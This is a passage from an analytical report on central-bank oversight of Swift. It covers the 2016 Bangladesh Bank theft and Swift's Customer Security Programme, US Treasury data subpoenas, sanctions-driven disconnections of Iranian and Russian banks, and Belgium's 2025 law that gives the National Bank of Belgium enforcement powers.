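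This pressure depends on customers who matter to the provider. CPMI-IOSCO's *FMIs’ reliance on third-party service providers* (2026) reports that infrastructures have trouble obtaining and enforcing suitable contract terms, especially with larger technology companies, because they may account for little of a provider's revenue despite their importance to the financial system. The Clearing House made a similar argument twelve years earlier. At a discussion with the international committees, some providers also questioned whether it was practical to take part in tests with all their clients. Swift is in a different position because financial institutions and infrastructures are its main customers and also own it.

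Central banks also have influence as operators of payment systems whose users rely on Swift. For example, Swift had planned to start migrating to ISO 20022 in November 2022. The ECB then delayed the change in the euro area's own systems by four months, and Swift, at its users' request, moved its start date to March 2023 to match. The ECB did not need a recommendation from the Oversight Group for this. The case shows that central banks can affect Swift's plans through the systems they run, but it does not show that Swift would give way to them if its users disagreed.

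The influence of bank supervision is harder to establish. The Federal Reserve supervises JPMorgan and Citi, and the ECB supervises BNP Paribas. All three banks have senior people on Swift's board, and both authorities help oversee Swift. A director whose employer deals with the same central bank every week has an obvious reason to take its concerns seriously, but this influence is only inferred from the board's membership. None of the published accounts describes a central bank using its power over a shareholder to influence Swift. Doing so would be hard to justify, because the law gives supervisors their powers to keep banks sound, not to settle disputes with Swift.

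Reputation probably matters to how Swift responds. An outage or a break-in would damage confidence in Swift, which gives the company its own reason to fix weaknesses. A critical report from the overseers would not damage public confidence in the same way, because they keep it confidential, and most customers could not easily leave anyway. An ordinary recommendation therefore mostly affects Swift's standing with a small group of central bankers and with the directors who hear their criticism. That may still be strong pressure, since the same people will be back the next year.

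Swift also had reason to think that Belgium could legislate. The IMF recommended in 2018 that Belgium consider legal powers, and by 2024 the overseers were openly preparing a law. Cooperation might have helped Swift delay the law or keep it close to existing practice. The public record shows that legislation was a real possibility, but not that this changed any particular decision. The possibility also explains little about the early years, when legislation was a more distant prospect.

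Swift may also have cooperated because the overseers rarely asked for anything it strongly opposed. Its owners want a secure and reliable network too, and the overseers' expectations let the company choose how to provide one. A stronger test of persuasion would be an expensive recommendation that the owners did not want to pay for, such as another data centre to protect countries with little traffic. The NBB has not published such a case, so Swift's cooperation could reflect the overseers' influence, a shared interest, or both. The strongest sources of that influence seem to be the legal pressure on Swift's customers and the central banks' own role in payments, neither of which is purely persuasion.

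### Weaknesses and the overseers' reply

The lack of penalties mattered most in disagreements over money or time. A company that accepts a recommendation in principle can still put off the work, and an overseer without powers can do little except keep asking. The IMF's call for stronger powers and the overseers' later support for a law suggest that both thought persuasion had limits.

Secrecy also makes the oversight hard to evaluate. Outsiders do not learn how many recommendations the overseers made, how many Swift accepted or how long the work took. They cannot conclude from Swift's good record that the oversight works, because Swift's engineers may deserve the credit, or nothing may have seriously tested the system.

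The overseers' reply on enforcement was to keep their method and back it with law. Boeckx wrote in Financial Forum that they intended to write parts of the framework into law as a "legal backstop", without fundamentally changing its content or objectives. This is reasonable if cooperation usually succeeds and compulsion is necessary only when it fails. A company may well be more open with overseers who do not treat each admission as grounds for a fine.

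There are also good reasons for confidentiality. Publication could help attackers, and staff might say less in interviews if they expected to read their answers in a report. These reasons justify withholding the details of a weakness, but not every figure about the overseers' work. The NBB could publish the number of open recommendations, their average age and the share that Swift had completed on time, without showing attackers where to look. Those figures would show whether Swift did what the central banks asked, though they would not prove that the oversight had made it safer.

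## The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016 and the security of Swift's customers

In early February 2016, thieves broke into the computer systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent forged Swift messages to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank had an account. They tried to steal $951 million, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2016). Later accounts often round this up; Swift's Pat Antonacci, for example, put it at $1 billion.

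The New York Fed paid out $101 million before it became suspicious and refused the remaining 30 requests, according to *Bangladesh Bank theft shines light on cyber risk*, an article on Risk.net. A bank in Sri Lanka received $20 million of this and later returned it, according to *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express. The other $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila, and most of it disappeared into casinos.

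The Philippine authorities recovered about $15 million from a casino owner and handed it to Bangladesh. In August 2016 a second Reuters story in Fortune (2016) gave the amount recovered as $18 million, which may have included money that the authorities had secured but not yet handed over. About $66 million was still missing in November 2026, according to a report in Bengali by the news site bdnews24.com (2026). That is about 7% of what the thieves had tried to take.

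The legal cases have moved slowly. In 2018 the US government charged a North Korean programmer over the theft and several other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, he belonged to a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government, though no court has tried the charges. A Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025, but Bangladeshi news reports still described the money as missing a year later. Bangladesh Bank is also suing RCBC in the New York Supreme Court, and *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) was still open in March. In Bangladesh, the police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time on 25 November 2026.

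### A failure outside Swift's network

Swift wrote in its *Annual Review 2016* that it had no indication that anyone had compromised its network or core messaging services. Swift had an interest in this conclusion, but the IMF also wrote in 2018 that hackers had got in through Swift's users and had not penetrated the core network. The measure that matters most for financial stability is availability, and Swift's main messaging service was available 99.997% of the time in 2016, with about 16 minutes of downtime in the year.

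Swift confirms which institution a message comes from. The forged messages came from Bangladesh Bank's own connection, so they looked to Swift and the New York Fed like the bank's instructions. Bangladesh Bank's security had failed, but there were other weak points too. iTnews' *Central banks seek global cyber standards after Bangladesh heist* mentions missed warning signs and miscommunication between Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed.

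Other customers had the same weakness. In May 2016 Swift disclosed that attackers had hit another bank in a similar way. Swift later acknowledged in *The Evolving Cyber Threat to the Banking Community* that the February attack was not the first fraud of this kind, although its scale and sophistication were new.

The theft exposed a gap between Swift's overseers and the banks' national supervisors. Each supervisor dealt only with its own country's banks, and no authorities shared responsibility for the connection between a bank and Swift. This mattered because a bank that receives an instruction relies on the security of the bank that sent it, which may be in a country whose supervisor the receiving bank has never dealt with.

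Bangladesh Bank was a particularly hard case because, as a central bank, it supervised other banks but had no ordinary bank supervisor of its own. It also had no seat in any of the overseers' groups. The New York Fed was one of the overseers and had better access to information about Swift's security than almost any other bank. It still paid out $101 million, because that information did not show whether Bangladesh Bank's computers were safe.

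### Who acted in 2016

The Bank of England made the first known official response in a major economy. In the second half of April 2016 it told the banks it regulated to review their cybersecurity, according to sources cited in a Reuters report in Business Insurance (2016). The Bank was also one of Swift's overseers, but it gave this order as a supervisor, and only to those banks.

Swift announced its Customer Security Programme in May. In a speech that Swift published, its chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, said the company was stepping up "as our owners and overseers expect us to". On 30 August Swift wrote to its customers about new attacks and threatened that, if they did not install its security updates, it would report them to their regulators or counterparties, according to Central Banking's *Swift threatens to report users who fail to update software*.

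The overseers' own request to bank regulators became public in September. Their update urged regulators to scrutinise how banks protected their Swift systems, according to Fortune's *Banks Need Tighter SWIFT Security, Central Banks Warn* (2016). The overseers wanted banks to follow Swift's security guidance closely and look for new ways to reduce the risk, and said they would consider further measures that regulators could make compulsory. The update was undated, so they may have sent it weeks earlier. Reuters attributed it to the Oversight Forum, the wider of the overseers' groups, but described a group of ten central banks, which sounds more like the G10.

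Central banks also set up a task force on the security of payments between banks, with the National Bank of Belgium (NBB) in a leading role, according to a Reuters source in the iTnews article.

From the public record, Swift seems to have designed the programme with the overseers' support. Leibbrandt's remark suggests that they had pressed him in private, but Swift had strong reasons to act anyway. Its customers were losing money through messages sent over its network, and a bank that could not trust those messages would have to check each large payment some other way.

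### How the Customer Security Programme works

The programme is a set of security rules for the computers that customers use to connect to Swift. Swift published the first version on 31 March 2017 and that July opened an online tool for customers to submit their declarations. All users had to submit one by the end of 2017, according to a timetable published by CEMLA (2017), an association of Latin American central banks.

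Swift divides its security requirements, which it calls controls, into two types. Mandatory controls are the minimum for every user, while advisory controls are good practice. Swift reviews the list every year with contributions from the overseers and its shareholders' National Member Groups. It sometimes introduces a control as advisory and makes it mandatory later, which gives users time to prepare. For 2024, it made mandatory a formerly advisory control on protecting critical activities that users outsource, because more users were relying on outside firms and cloud computing. Users get about a year and a half to adapt to each new version of the list.

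Each user has to declare every year whether it complies, which Swift calls self-attestation. At first, a bank could assess itself. Since mid-2021, Swift has also required an independent assessment by an outside firm or by the bank's own risk managers or internal auditors, as long as they are independent of the people who run the system. A bank that attests without this assessment counts as non-compliant, even if its security is good.

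The National Bank of Belgium reported that the quality of assessors' work was inconsistent and that some assessments exceeded their intended scope and budget. Swift began certifying assessors in 2023, partly because customers had asked for a list of people they could trust.

Swift also lets users consult one another's attestations. A Tokyo bank that holds yen for a Brussels bank can read the Brussels bank's attestation before deciding how closely to check its instructions. The Tokyo bank has a direct interest in the Brussels bank's security, since it could end up paying a thief. Large correspondent banks can put a lot of pressure on small banks in this way, because a small bank may depend on a single correspondent for its dollars or yen.

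As a last step, Swift reserved the right to report users to their supervisors, from January 2018 if they had not submitted an attestation, and from January 2019 also if they had submitted one but did not comply. Supervisors can also look up their own banks' attestations in a separate tool. Under this timetable, the penalty for non-compliance was therefore exposure to people with power over the bank, rather than disconnection from the network.

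Swift has relaxed the rules for some low-risk customers. More than 1,100 Swift addresses, such as those of companies that use Swift to view their accounts, only receive messages. Yearly assessments were expensive for these customers and did little to prevent fraud. Swift therefore offered to exempt them from the independent assessment if they let it block all outgoing messages from their addresses. Swift could then replace a promise about the customer's security with a technical restriction that it controls. These customers still have to attest every year.

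### Compliance and reported fraud

According to the National Bank of Belgium, 87% of Swift's customers had a valid attestation at the end of 2022, and 79% of those declared that they complied with all the mandatory controls. That is about 69% of all customers. A year later the figures were 86% and 84%. If the 84% again refers only to customers that had attested, about 72% of all customers declared full compliance at the end of 2023, and about 3,300 did not.

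These customers probably send few messages, since institutions with independently assessed attestations account for about 99% of Swift's traffic. This is reassuring about the network as a whole but less so about theft, because the number of messages a bank sends matters little to thieves, who need one with weak security and a well-funded account abroad. In 2016, thieves stole $81 million through messages sent from one such bank.

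The main evidence that the programme works is the number of frauds. In October 2017 the programme's head, Stephen Gilderdale, told Reuters that hackers were still trying but that the new controls had helped stop many attempts (Firstpost, *SWIFT official reveals that hackers continue to target its bank messaging system*, 2017). The thieves also changed their methods. Three years after the Bangladesh theft, the typical fraudulent payment had fallen from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million, according to Finadium's summary of Swift's study. Smaller payments attract less attention, so this could mean that banks had become better at spotting large ones.

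Swift told its overseers that customers had reported no incident since the start of 2021 in which someone sent a fraudulent message over the network, and the NBB published this in its 2024 report. A year earlier, the NBB had written that nobody sent a fraudulent message in 2021 or 2022. The later wording is more accurate, because Swift can only count the cases it hears about. Vincent Versluys of the NBB wrote the section on Swift in the 2025 article by Goret, de Guzman and colleagues, but it does not update this information, so the record covers about three years.

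### How much of this the programme explains

Three years without a reported case is a striking result after the attacks of 2016 and 2017. The programme probably contributed, because it made thousands of banks fix the kind of weakness the thieves had used. But there are two reasons to be careful with the evidence.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with an interest in a good result. Banks report their own compliance and their own incidents, and Swift passes the totals to the overseers. A bank that has lost money may prefer to keep quiet. Bangladesh Bank went to the police on 15 March 2016, more than five weeks after the theft, and its governor resigned the same day. A large theft would probably still come to light, because the bank that paid out the money would want to know what happened. Small frauds, which had become the usual kind by 2019, would be easier to hide. The incident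 count excludes attacks that the victim stopped before a message went out.

The other problem is that much else changed at the same time. The theft from Bangladesh Bank gave other banks their own reasons to spend more on security, and supervisors such as the Bank of England ordered reviews. Correspondent banks may have started to question unusual payments sooner, and thieves may have found easier targets, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. The run of years without a reported fraud began in January 2021, about six months before Swift introduced independent assessments, so those assessments cannot explain how it started, though they may have helped it continue.

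Swift could test the programme better than anyone else. It set up a team in 2016 to investigate customers' incidents, and it knows which customers had attested and when. It could compare how often attackers succeeded between 2018 and 2020 at banks that met the controls and at similar banks that did not. The NBB's 2023 and 2024 reports do not include such a comparison. Outside specialists could also check a random sample of attestations, including those that a bank's own staff had assessed. About half of the users with an independent assessment rely on an internal one.

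### Setting standards through the provider

The case is stronger evidence of Swift's reach than of the programme's effect on fraud. Within about a year of the theft, Swift had written a common set of security rules for more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. No single authority could have done this. The Bank of England could give orders to British banks, and the G10 central banks together could cover many of the world's largest banks, but none of them had power over a bank in Bangladesh. A treaty or a set of matching national laws would have taken far longer. Swift could act quickly because these institutions were already its customers and few could do without it.

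Swift's security controls for customers gave the overseers a way to influence banks they could not reach directly, without a new law. The overseers comment on the controls each year, and Swift then applies them to all its customers. The overseers also receive regular figures on how many customers attest and how often customers look at one another's attestations.

But the arrangement also lets a private company, and the central banks that advise it, influence how banks must spend money in countries that had little part in the decision. A bank in a country without a seat among the overseers can comment through its National Member Group, if there is one, but otherwise has to accept the rules or leave the network. This is easier to defend for basic security, which protects the bank as well as its counterparties, than for a more controversial requirement.

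Swift's interests also affect how it assigns responsibility for security. In a statement on the programme, Swift called security "a shared responsibility" but said each customer was responsible for its own systems. This is reasonable, since Swift does not run those systems. It also suits Swift, because after a theft people will first ask whether the customer followed the rules, rather than whether Swift could have spotted the strange payments itself.

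### Supervisors and the unused data

Swift can write rules and collect declarations, but it cannot inspect a bank the way a supervisor can. The programme therefore depends on supervisors to follow up, for example by visiting a bank that has declared full compliance for years without an outside assessment.

Supervisors have used the attestations less than the overseers expected. Swift's trouble finding the right authorities in countries that have several cannot fully explain this, because the NBB was referring to supervisors that already had access. Some may have had better information from their own inspections, or may not have trusted banks' declarations about themselves. The NBB does not report how many supervisors had access or how often they used it.

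The overseers could not order supervisors to look at the data or order Swift to collect it. For 2024 the NBB planned to raise the subject at a meeting of the Oversight Forum and encourage national authorities to push their banks harder. Eight years after the theft, the information needed to close the gap between Swift's overseers and the banks' supervisors was available in one place, but supervisors still did not have to use it.

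## Government demands outside the overseers' remit: US data requests and sanctions

The overseers treated the security of customers' computers as partly their concern, although they had no power over those customers. They took a narrower view of their role when governments made demands of Swift. They knew for four years that the US Treasury was collecting Swift messages and decided that the matter was not theirs to judge. The public record also shows no role for them in the decisions to disconnect Iranian and Russian banks.

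### How the US Treasury obtained the messages

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending administrative subpoenas to Swift's operating centre in the United States. An administrative subpoena is a government official's order to produce information. Swift's other operating centre was in Europe, and both centres kept a copy of every message for 124 days in case data was lost or banks had a dispute. The message for a payment from Ghent to Milan was therefore also stored in the United States, even if no American bank was involved.

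By 2006 Swift had received and complied with 64 of these subpoenas, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Avis relatif à la transmission de données à caractère personnel* (2006). It had not complied with the few subpoenas it received before 2001. In some cases it had already deleted the data. In others it could argue that a bank could provide the information more easily, or that it had no tool for searching its messages for a person's name.

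The Treasury avoided the last problem by asking for messages in bulk. A subpoena covered certain countries over a period of days or weeks, and Swift copied the messages into a database on the Treasury's premises, known as the black box. The Treasury's own software then decrypted them and searched for suspects' names. Swift would not tell the Belgian Privacy Commission how many messages the black box held, because the Treasury considered the number important to national security. But Swift confirmed that US law entitled the Treasury to demand all of its messages, which would have been about 2.5 billion for 2005 alone.

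Swift negotiated rather than challenge the subpoenas in a US court. The Treasury agreed to search the black box only for specific terrorism investigations. From 2002 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton audited the process, and two Swift employees with security clearance could watch searches in real time and block them. The employees checked a sample of searches at first and later all of them. These were substantial concessions for a private company to win, but no privacy authority took part in checking them, and Swift did not tell its customers about the arrangement.

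### What the overseers knew and whom they told

The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. Within days the National Bank of Belgium said that the subpoenas were "outside the purview of central bank oversight" because they did not affect financial stability. It added that the overseers had no authority to approve or prohibit Swift's compliance.

The NBB confirmed to the Belgian Privacy Commission that it had known about the subpoenas since February 2002. The ECB learned of them in June 2002, according to *Statement by the President of the ECB at the public hearing* (Trichet, 2006). The G10 central banks discussed the subpoenas during 2002 and concluded that they fell outside the oversight of Swift. Trichet insisted that the overseers had never given Swift their "blessing" and could not have done so.

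A Swift spokesman told The Register (2006) that the overseers "didn't feel obliged to inform their governments", but at least the Dutch government knew. In a March 2007 parliamentary debate (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Vragen van het lid Vendrik aan de minister van Financiën*), a Dutch opposition member said that the country's central bank and finance ministry had both known since 2002. The finance minister, Wouter Bos, replied that the government had looked at the privacy aspects at the time and seen no problem. According to the opposition member, nobody had told the Dutch privacy authority.

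Swift is a Belgian company, and Belgian privacy law applied to it wherever it processed the data. Bos defended the government's judgement partly by saying that Swift was an American company giving data to American authorities on American soil. A privacy authority would probably have spotted the error, so it mattered which officials heard about the subpoenas.

Trichet gave three reasons for the ECB's silence. Swift had asked the central banks to use its information only for oversight, the memoranda between the central banks required confidentiality, and the ECB's own statute bound it to professional secrecy. He also argued that moral suasion depends on trust, so Swift had to be able to share sensitive information without worrying about where it would end up. This is a serious argument because moral suasion was almost the only tool the overseers had.

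The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, was not convinced. It pointed out that the central banks had not yet formalised their confidentiality arrangements for Swift in 2002, and signed the memoranda only in 2004 and 2005. More importantly, the overseers could have acted without revealing any secrets, by recommending that Swift deal with the privacy problem and take it to the responsible authorities itself.

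Secrecy is a poor answer to this argument, because Swift already knew everything the overseers would have discussed with it. US law restricted disclosure of the subpoenas, which may have made it risky for Swift to follow such a recommendation. But Swift had informed a dozen central banks, so some confidential contact with public authorities was evidently possible. A better defence for the overseers was that their remit did not cover privacy.

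### What the privacy authorities found

In September 2006 the Belgian Privacy Commission concluded that Swift had broken Belgian privacy law. The case depended largely on whether Swift was a "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, or a "processor", which follows someone else's instructions. Swift said it was a processor and compared itself to a postal service. The Commission disagreed, because Swift had negotiated with the US Treasury and decided to comply with its data requests without telling its 7,800 customers. After the press reported the transfers, an Austrian bank asked Swift to stop them, but Swift refused.

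The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) acknowledged that Swift was caught between American and European law but found it had made "substantial errors of judgement". Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt said his government would not take legal action to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*.

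The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's national privacy authorities, reached a similar conclusion in its *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006). It held that Swift bore most of the responsibility but shared it with the banks that used its service. It also argued that Swift should have foreseen the subpoenas when it chose to keep a copy of all its data in the United States.

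Swift replied that the overseers had proposed copying the data to another continent for security and reliability. If so, technical oversight had helped expose the data to a foreign government, though the overseers' responsibility was limited because Swift had opened its US centre in the 1970s, long before the joint oversight began. The Working Party answered that Swift could have put the second copy in a country with adequate privacy law, such as Canada. The dispute showed that data centres should not be judged by resilience alone, because a second centre on another continent protects against floods and power cuts but also gives another state the power to demand the data.

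In an opinion of February 2007, the EDPS found that the ECB, as an overseer, did not control how Swift processed data and so was not legally responsible for that processing. But the ECB was also a Swift customer, and the EDPS held it jointly responsible for the personal data in the salaries and invoices it paid over the network. The ECB also helped design the euro area's payment systems, and the EDPS considered it unacceptable for these systems to keep exposing Europeans' data to foreign authorities without proper safeguards.

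The EDPS told the ECB that relying only on people's consent would not be satisfactory. On the day of the opinion, the ECB announced in its *Remarks by the European Central Bank on the oversight of SWIFT* (2007) that it would ask its staff and individual suppliers for consent, and that it could not process payments for anyone who refused. The ECB had looked for an alternative to Swift and found none feasible. Consent means little when people who refuse it can't be paid, so the ECB's answer mostly showed how dependent on Swift even an overseer was.

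The EDPS and the Working Party also wanted the overseers to consider privacy compliance where it could affect financial stability. Privacy breaches might cause bank customers to lose trust or lead a privacy authority to order Swift to stop processing data. The ECB rejected this because the law gave responsibility for privacy to other authorities. Central bankers should not decide what privacy law requires. But an order that stopped Swift's messages would have been the kind of disruption the overseers worried about, and they could have assessed that risk without ruling on the law.

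The Belgian Privacy Commission later became much more sympathetic to Swift. Its *Beslissing van 9 december 2008* (2008) closed the case after an 18-month procedure in which Swift could defend itself. The Commission found that Swift now complied with Belgian law and could not have escaped the subpoenas while it kept the data in the United States. It reasoned that, because the EU had since accepted safeguards from the Treasury that were almost the same as those Swift had negotiated, it would be contradictory to claim that the earlier transfers had lacked adequate protection.

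Swift (2008) welcomed the decision as confirmation that it respected data protection law. The decision weakens the harsher findings of 2006, at least on how well Swift had protected the data. It is less helpful to the overseers, because the Commission thought that earlier contact with the European privacy authorities would probably have led to different conditions for the transfers, even though Swift would still have had to comply.

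### Moving the data and the agreement of 2010

Swift responded to the dispute by redesigning its network. It also had commercial and technical reasons, but said the change would allay privacy concerns about the subpoenas. It planned a new operating centre in Switzerland so that it could keep intra-European messages at its European centres. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* put the one-off investment at €150 million.

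Some people in counter-terrorism opposed the move to Switzerland. Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009) reports that Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge who had reviewed the US programme for the European Commission, warned that the move might seriously weaken the programme.

Swift introduced the new structure on 1 January 2010 and stopped keeping US copies of messages between European banks. The Treasury could therefore no longer obtain those messages with a subpoena to the US centre. Although US law had not changed, the United States now had to negotiate with the EU for access.

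The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. According to EU Monitor, a second came into force on 1 August for five years and has since renewed annually, as it does unless either side objects. The Treasury sends its requests to Swift, and Europol, the EU's police agency, checks them before Swift hands over data. The agreement excludes payments made under SEPA, the common scheme for euro transfers. In *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, Swift welcomed the legal certainty and noted that the agreement could also cover other messaging companies, though only Swift had been designated.

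The programme continued on this basis. The European Commission's 2022 review credited it with more than 58,000 investigative leads for EU countries between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. This is evidence that investigators received a lot of information, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented, because a lead may go nowhere.

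Swift's investment in the Swiss centre and the EU's negotiations addressed privacy, which the overseers had considered outside their role. The overseers could examine the centre's reliability, but not the privacy concerns that led Swift to build it.

### Iran: an EU order in 2012 and US pressure in 2018

Governments also use sanctions to make Swift stop carrying certain banks' messages. In March 2012 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned companies from providing financial messaging services to Iranian banks that it had sanctioned over Iran's nuclear programme. Swift is a Belgian company, so the ban applied to it, and it disconnected the banks on 17 March.

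The United States had also been pressing Swift to act. In February a US Senate committee had approved a bill that threatened the company with sanctions if it continued to serve the Iranian banks. This may have made the EU act faster, but the order Swift had to obey came from the EU, and the overseers had no vote on it. When the EU lifted the ban in January 2016, under the nuclear agreement with Iran, Iranian banks began to reconnect.

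Unlike the first disconnection, the second went against EU policy. The United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its banking sanctions that November. The EU still supported the agreement and had extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin warned that Swift could itself face sanctions if it served the Iranian banks the United States had listed.

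On 5 November 2018 Swift suspended some Iranian banks' access to its network. It called the decision regrettable and said it was acting in the interest of the stability and integrity of the global financial system, but did not mention the US sanctions. No EU law required the suspension. Swift made the decision itself, under pressure from the United States, where it had a data centre and many of its most important customers.

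Swift's explanation suggests that political disputes and financial stability are not separate subjects. If US sanctions had prevented American banks from using Swift, the disruption could have been worse than that caused by most technical failures. The overseers therefore had good reason to study the threat, even if it was not their job to decide which Iranian banks should have access. They have published no account of their role, so outsiders cannot tell whether they discussed the threat with Swift.

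In September 2025, after UN sanctions on Iran came back into force, the EU restored banking sanctions that it had lifted in 2016. This aligned European and American policy again and removed the conflict Swift had faced in 2018.

### Russia and Belarus from 2022

Swift disconnected Russian banks in 2022 because an EU regulation required it to, although the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had also publicly supported the measure. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February, the Council of the EU banned messaging services to seven Russian banks, and Swift disconnected them on 12 March. The EU added three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest.

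By the end of the year Swift had disconnected ten Russian and four Belarusian banks. The ban also covered Russian and Belarusian entities in which a sanctioned bank directly or indirectly owned more than 50% (Vermeulen, Collaert and colleagues, 2023, *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report 2023*). Swift therefore had to track changes in its customers' ownership, since a share sale could bring a permitted customer under the ban.

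The EU decided which banks to exclude from Swift partly on economic grounds. In 2022 it let Gazprombank, which handled many of Europe's payments for Russian gas, stay on the network. Technical overseers would have had no obvious way to make that choice, because it meant weighing pressure on Russia against the loss of energy supplies.

The effect on traffic was large. Vermeulen and colleagues at the NBB report that by the end of 2022, messages sent to Russia had fallen by 55% and messages received from Russia by 60%. Messages sent to Belarus had fallen by 62% and messages received from Belarus by 70%. The decline began only in March and April.

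These figures reflect more than disconnection, because many banks that kept their access also did less business with Russia, either because of other sanctions or to avoid the risk. The figures also do not separate business that stopped from business that moved to other channels. Swift's total traffic still grew in 2022, only slightly more slowly than in previous years. Losing most of its Russian traffic therefore did little damage to Swift, while the excluded banks lost their usual way of reaching thousands of other banks.

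The overseers watched Swift more closely during 2022 to check that the network remained reliable. This gave them no say over the list of banks. The Bank of Russia's seat in the Oversight Forum did not protect Russian banks.

The EU added 13 Russian banks to the messaging ban in February 2025. In July it replaced the ban with a prohibition on nearly all transactions with the listed banks and added another 22 banks to the list.

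After talks with the United States in March 2025, Russia demanded renewed Swift access for its agricultural bank, Rosselkhozbank, as a condition of a ceasefire in the Black Sea. The United States could not grant this alone because the EU had imposed the ban. The European Commission responded that a Russian withdrawal from Ukraine would be one of the main conditions for easing sanctions.

### Alternative networks

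The disconnections gave other countries a reason to build or expand networks outside European control. Russia's central bank had started developing its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed cutting Russia off. SPFS has been most useful inside Russia, where it let banks keep exchanging messages without Swift. Foreign banks that join take a legal risk. In June 2024 the EU banned European companies operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS.

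China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, is a more important alternative because it also settles payments, in yuan. According to China's central bank, the total value of CIPS payments rose by more than 40% in 2024, and the system processed about 8.2 million payments that year. Swift carried more than six times that many messages on an average day in 2024. The comparison is rough, since one payment can require several messages and some banks use Swift to send instructions to CIPS, but it suggests that CIPS was still far from replacing Swift.

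Europe's attempt to get around US pressure was much less successful. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran without ordinary cross-border payments. It completed only one transaction before its shareholders decided to close it in 2023. Even with a new channel, companies still feared that the United States would punish them for trading with Iran. A bank that leaves Swift may likewise still face sanctions.

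### Jurisdiction and the narrow remit

Joint oversight did not protect Swift from states with power over it. The United States could demand messages because Swift stored them there, and the EU could order disconnections because Swift was based in Belgium. In 2018 the United States also used the threat of sanctions to get a result that EU law did not require. Even if a provider had overseers from a dozen countries, a single country could still issue it a binding order.

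The narrow remit may have helped the arrangement survive. If the overseers had needed to approve the 2018 suspension, the Federal Reserve and the ECB might have had to either break with each other or oppose their own side's policy, and the group, which works by consensus, could easily have been unable to decide. Because they stayed out, the overseers could keep discussing data centres and cyberattacks while their governments disagreed about Iran.

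The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The overseers may have stayed together simply because each needed information about Swift and would have lost some of it by leaving. Disconnecting Russian banks was a weaker test than the 2018 Iranian case, because the governments of the twelve decision-making central banks mostly agreed about Russia.

Critics of the narrow remit argue that it left serious harms unexamined. Peter Hustinx, then European Data Protection Supervisor, told the European Parliament in October 2006 that the ECB had "at least a moral responsibility", the journalist Judith Crosbie reported. He thought the ECB could have informed the Belgian authorities. For four years, public institutions with detailed knowledge of Swift knew about a programme that affected the privacy of people across Europe, while the authorities responsible for privacy had no chance to examine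 it.

Sanctions can also harm innocent people, such as families sending money home or importers of medicine. When the EU orders a disconnection, its governments have to defend the decision and the excluded bank can challenge it in the EU's courts. It was harder to hold anyone accountable for the 2018 suspension, because Swift acted without a public order from the EU. The overseers were among the few outsiders with enough access to ask whether Swift had any other option.

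The overseers could fill this gap without ruling on privacy or foreign policy. The EDPS and the Working Party wanted them to include privacy compliance in their oversight, leave the privacy authorities' powers intact, and make sure the responsible authorities heard about such problems in time. Swift might tell the overseers less, however, if it expected them to pass the information on. In its 2008 decision, the Belgian Privacy Commission proposed a formal European channel through which a company could report a foreign demand in confidence and get official support in negotiating with the foreign government. Swift had no such help in 2001 and had to work out for itself how much of its customers' privacy it could protect.

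## The Belgian law of 2025: from persuasion to enforceable rules

For 27 years the central banks that oversaw Swift could recommend changes but not order them. The Belgian Act of 25 May 2025 gave one of them, the National Bank of Belgium (NBB), the power to inspect Swift, block some of its decisions, fine it and replace its managers. The Act came into force on 1 January 2026, but most of its duties bind a company only once the NBB has designated it as systemically important.

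### Why the overseers wanted a law

The Flemish Christian Democrat Koen Van den Heuvel and his co-sponsors argued for the law mainly on the grounds that the standards for Swift had fallen behind. In the explanatory notes to their bill, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024), they wrote that the overseers had last revised these standards in 2005. The five High-Level Expectations date from 2007, so the sponsors probably meant the wider framework. As far as the public record shows, Swift did not provoke the law by defying its overseers.

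Other authorities had since become much more specific about cyber risk. The sponsors cited international guidance for market infrastructures, the euro area central banks' expectations and the EU's DORA. From January 2025, Belgian banks had detailed legal duties to test their systems and report incidents, while Swift, which carried their messages, had only expectations to meet. The overseers wanted comparable conditions for both.

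The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (2024) had already announced a review of the framework. A year later, in the article by Goret and de Guzman, Vincent Versluys added off-the-shelf technology, competitive services and geopolitics to the reasons. He did not explain how legal powers would help with each, but the first two links are fairly clear. Off-the-shelf technology moves some risks to suppliers that have no relationship with the overseers, so a right to inspect those suppliers becomes more useful. Competition may tempt Swift to launch products sooner or spend less on resilience, which would weaken the shared interest that made persuasion work. The link to geopolitics is the vaguest. A legal duty to stay reliable may help a company resist pressure from rival governments, but a Belgian law cannot remove that pressure.

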